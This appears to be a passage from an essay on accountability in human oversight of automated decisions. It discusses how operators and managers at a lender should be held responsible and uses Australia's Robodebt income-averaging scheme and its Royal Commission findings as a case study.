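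These rules divide responsibility between companies and mostly let each company divide its share among its own staff. Managers decide the caseload, the budget and the settings, so they should answer for those decisions. The lender should record who chose the three-month window, who approved it and what they knew, in as much detail as it records an operator's override. The EDPS recommends regular training on oversight for top management, which would make it harder for top managers to plead ignorance.

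An operator should answer for what she could reasonably have done with the information, time and authority she had. Approving a friend's loan is misconduct, and so is signing 100 refusals without opening them when she had time to read them. Missing a payment that her screen didn't show is not misconduct.

A thin record can easily make the operator what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure she had little control over. Suppose the lender refuses the translator's application and the log contains only "Operator 07, confirmed, 14.32". Anyone looking for a culprit would find only the operator. If the log also showed that this was her ninety-first file that day, that her screen had three months of data and that she had asked in November for a full year, they would question her manager. The lender should therefore give operators a place to record concerns, require managers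 to reply there, and let operators see their own records.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the importance of records made by people far senior to the operator. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to reclaim welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their income. The scheme compared the fortnightly earnings they had declared with annual tax office figures divided evenly across the year.

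Irregular income was again the problem. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for the next six and truthfully declared no earnings. Averaging spreads her income across the year's 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

Before Robodebt, staff had reason to investigate a mismatch and could ask employers for payslips. The scheme removed much of that work and made recipients explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. If they didn't respond or couldn't find the evidence, they could be given a debt calculated from the averaged figure.

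The legal checks failed too. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging this way was inconsistent with the legislation, but the proposal to Cabinet did not mention the problem. From 2017 some tribunal members ruled that averages alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against these unpublished rulings and kept averaging other people's incomes. In August 2018 a law firm sent the department draft advice that also found the practice unlawful, but the department never had it finalised.

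Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior officials by email in early 2017 that the scheme was producing false debts. The scheme continued, but her emails later helped to show what those officials had been told.

The government abandoned debts based only on averaging in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In 2021 a judge of that court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

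A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and mainly held ministers and senior officials responsible. It found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister when the scheme began and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, which he denies. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department that operated the scheme, had failed to correct the misleading proposal. A log of overrides would have contained none of this, and the commission relied instead on Cabinet papers, legal advice, emails and testimony.

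The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times between them. The government repaid the money it had collected and paid A$112 million in compensation under a first settlement, then agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million. The national anti-corruption commission declined to investigate six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025.
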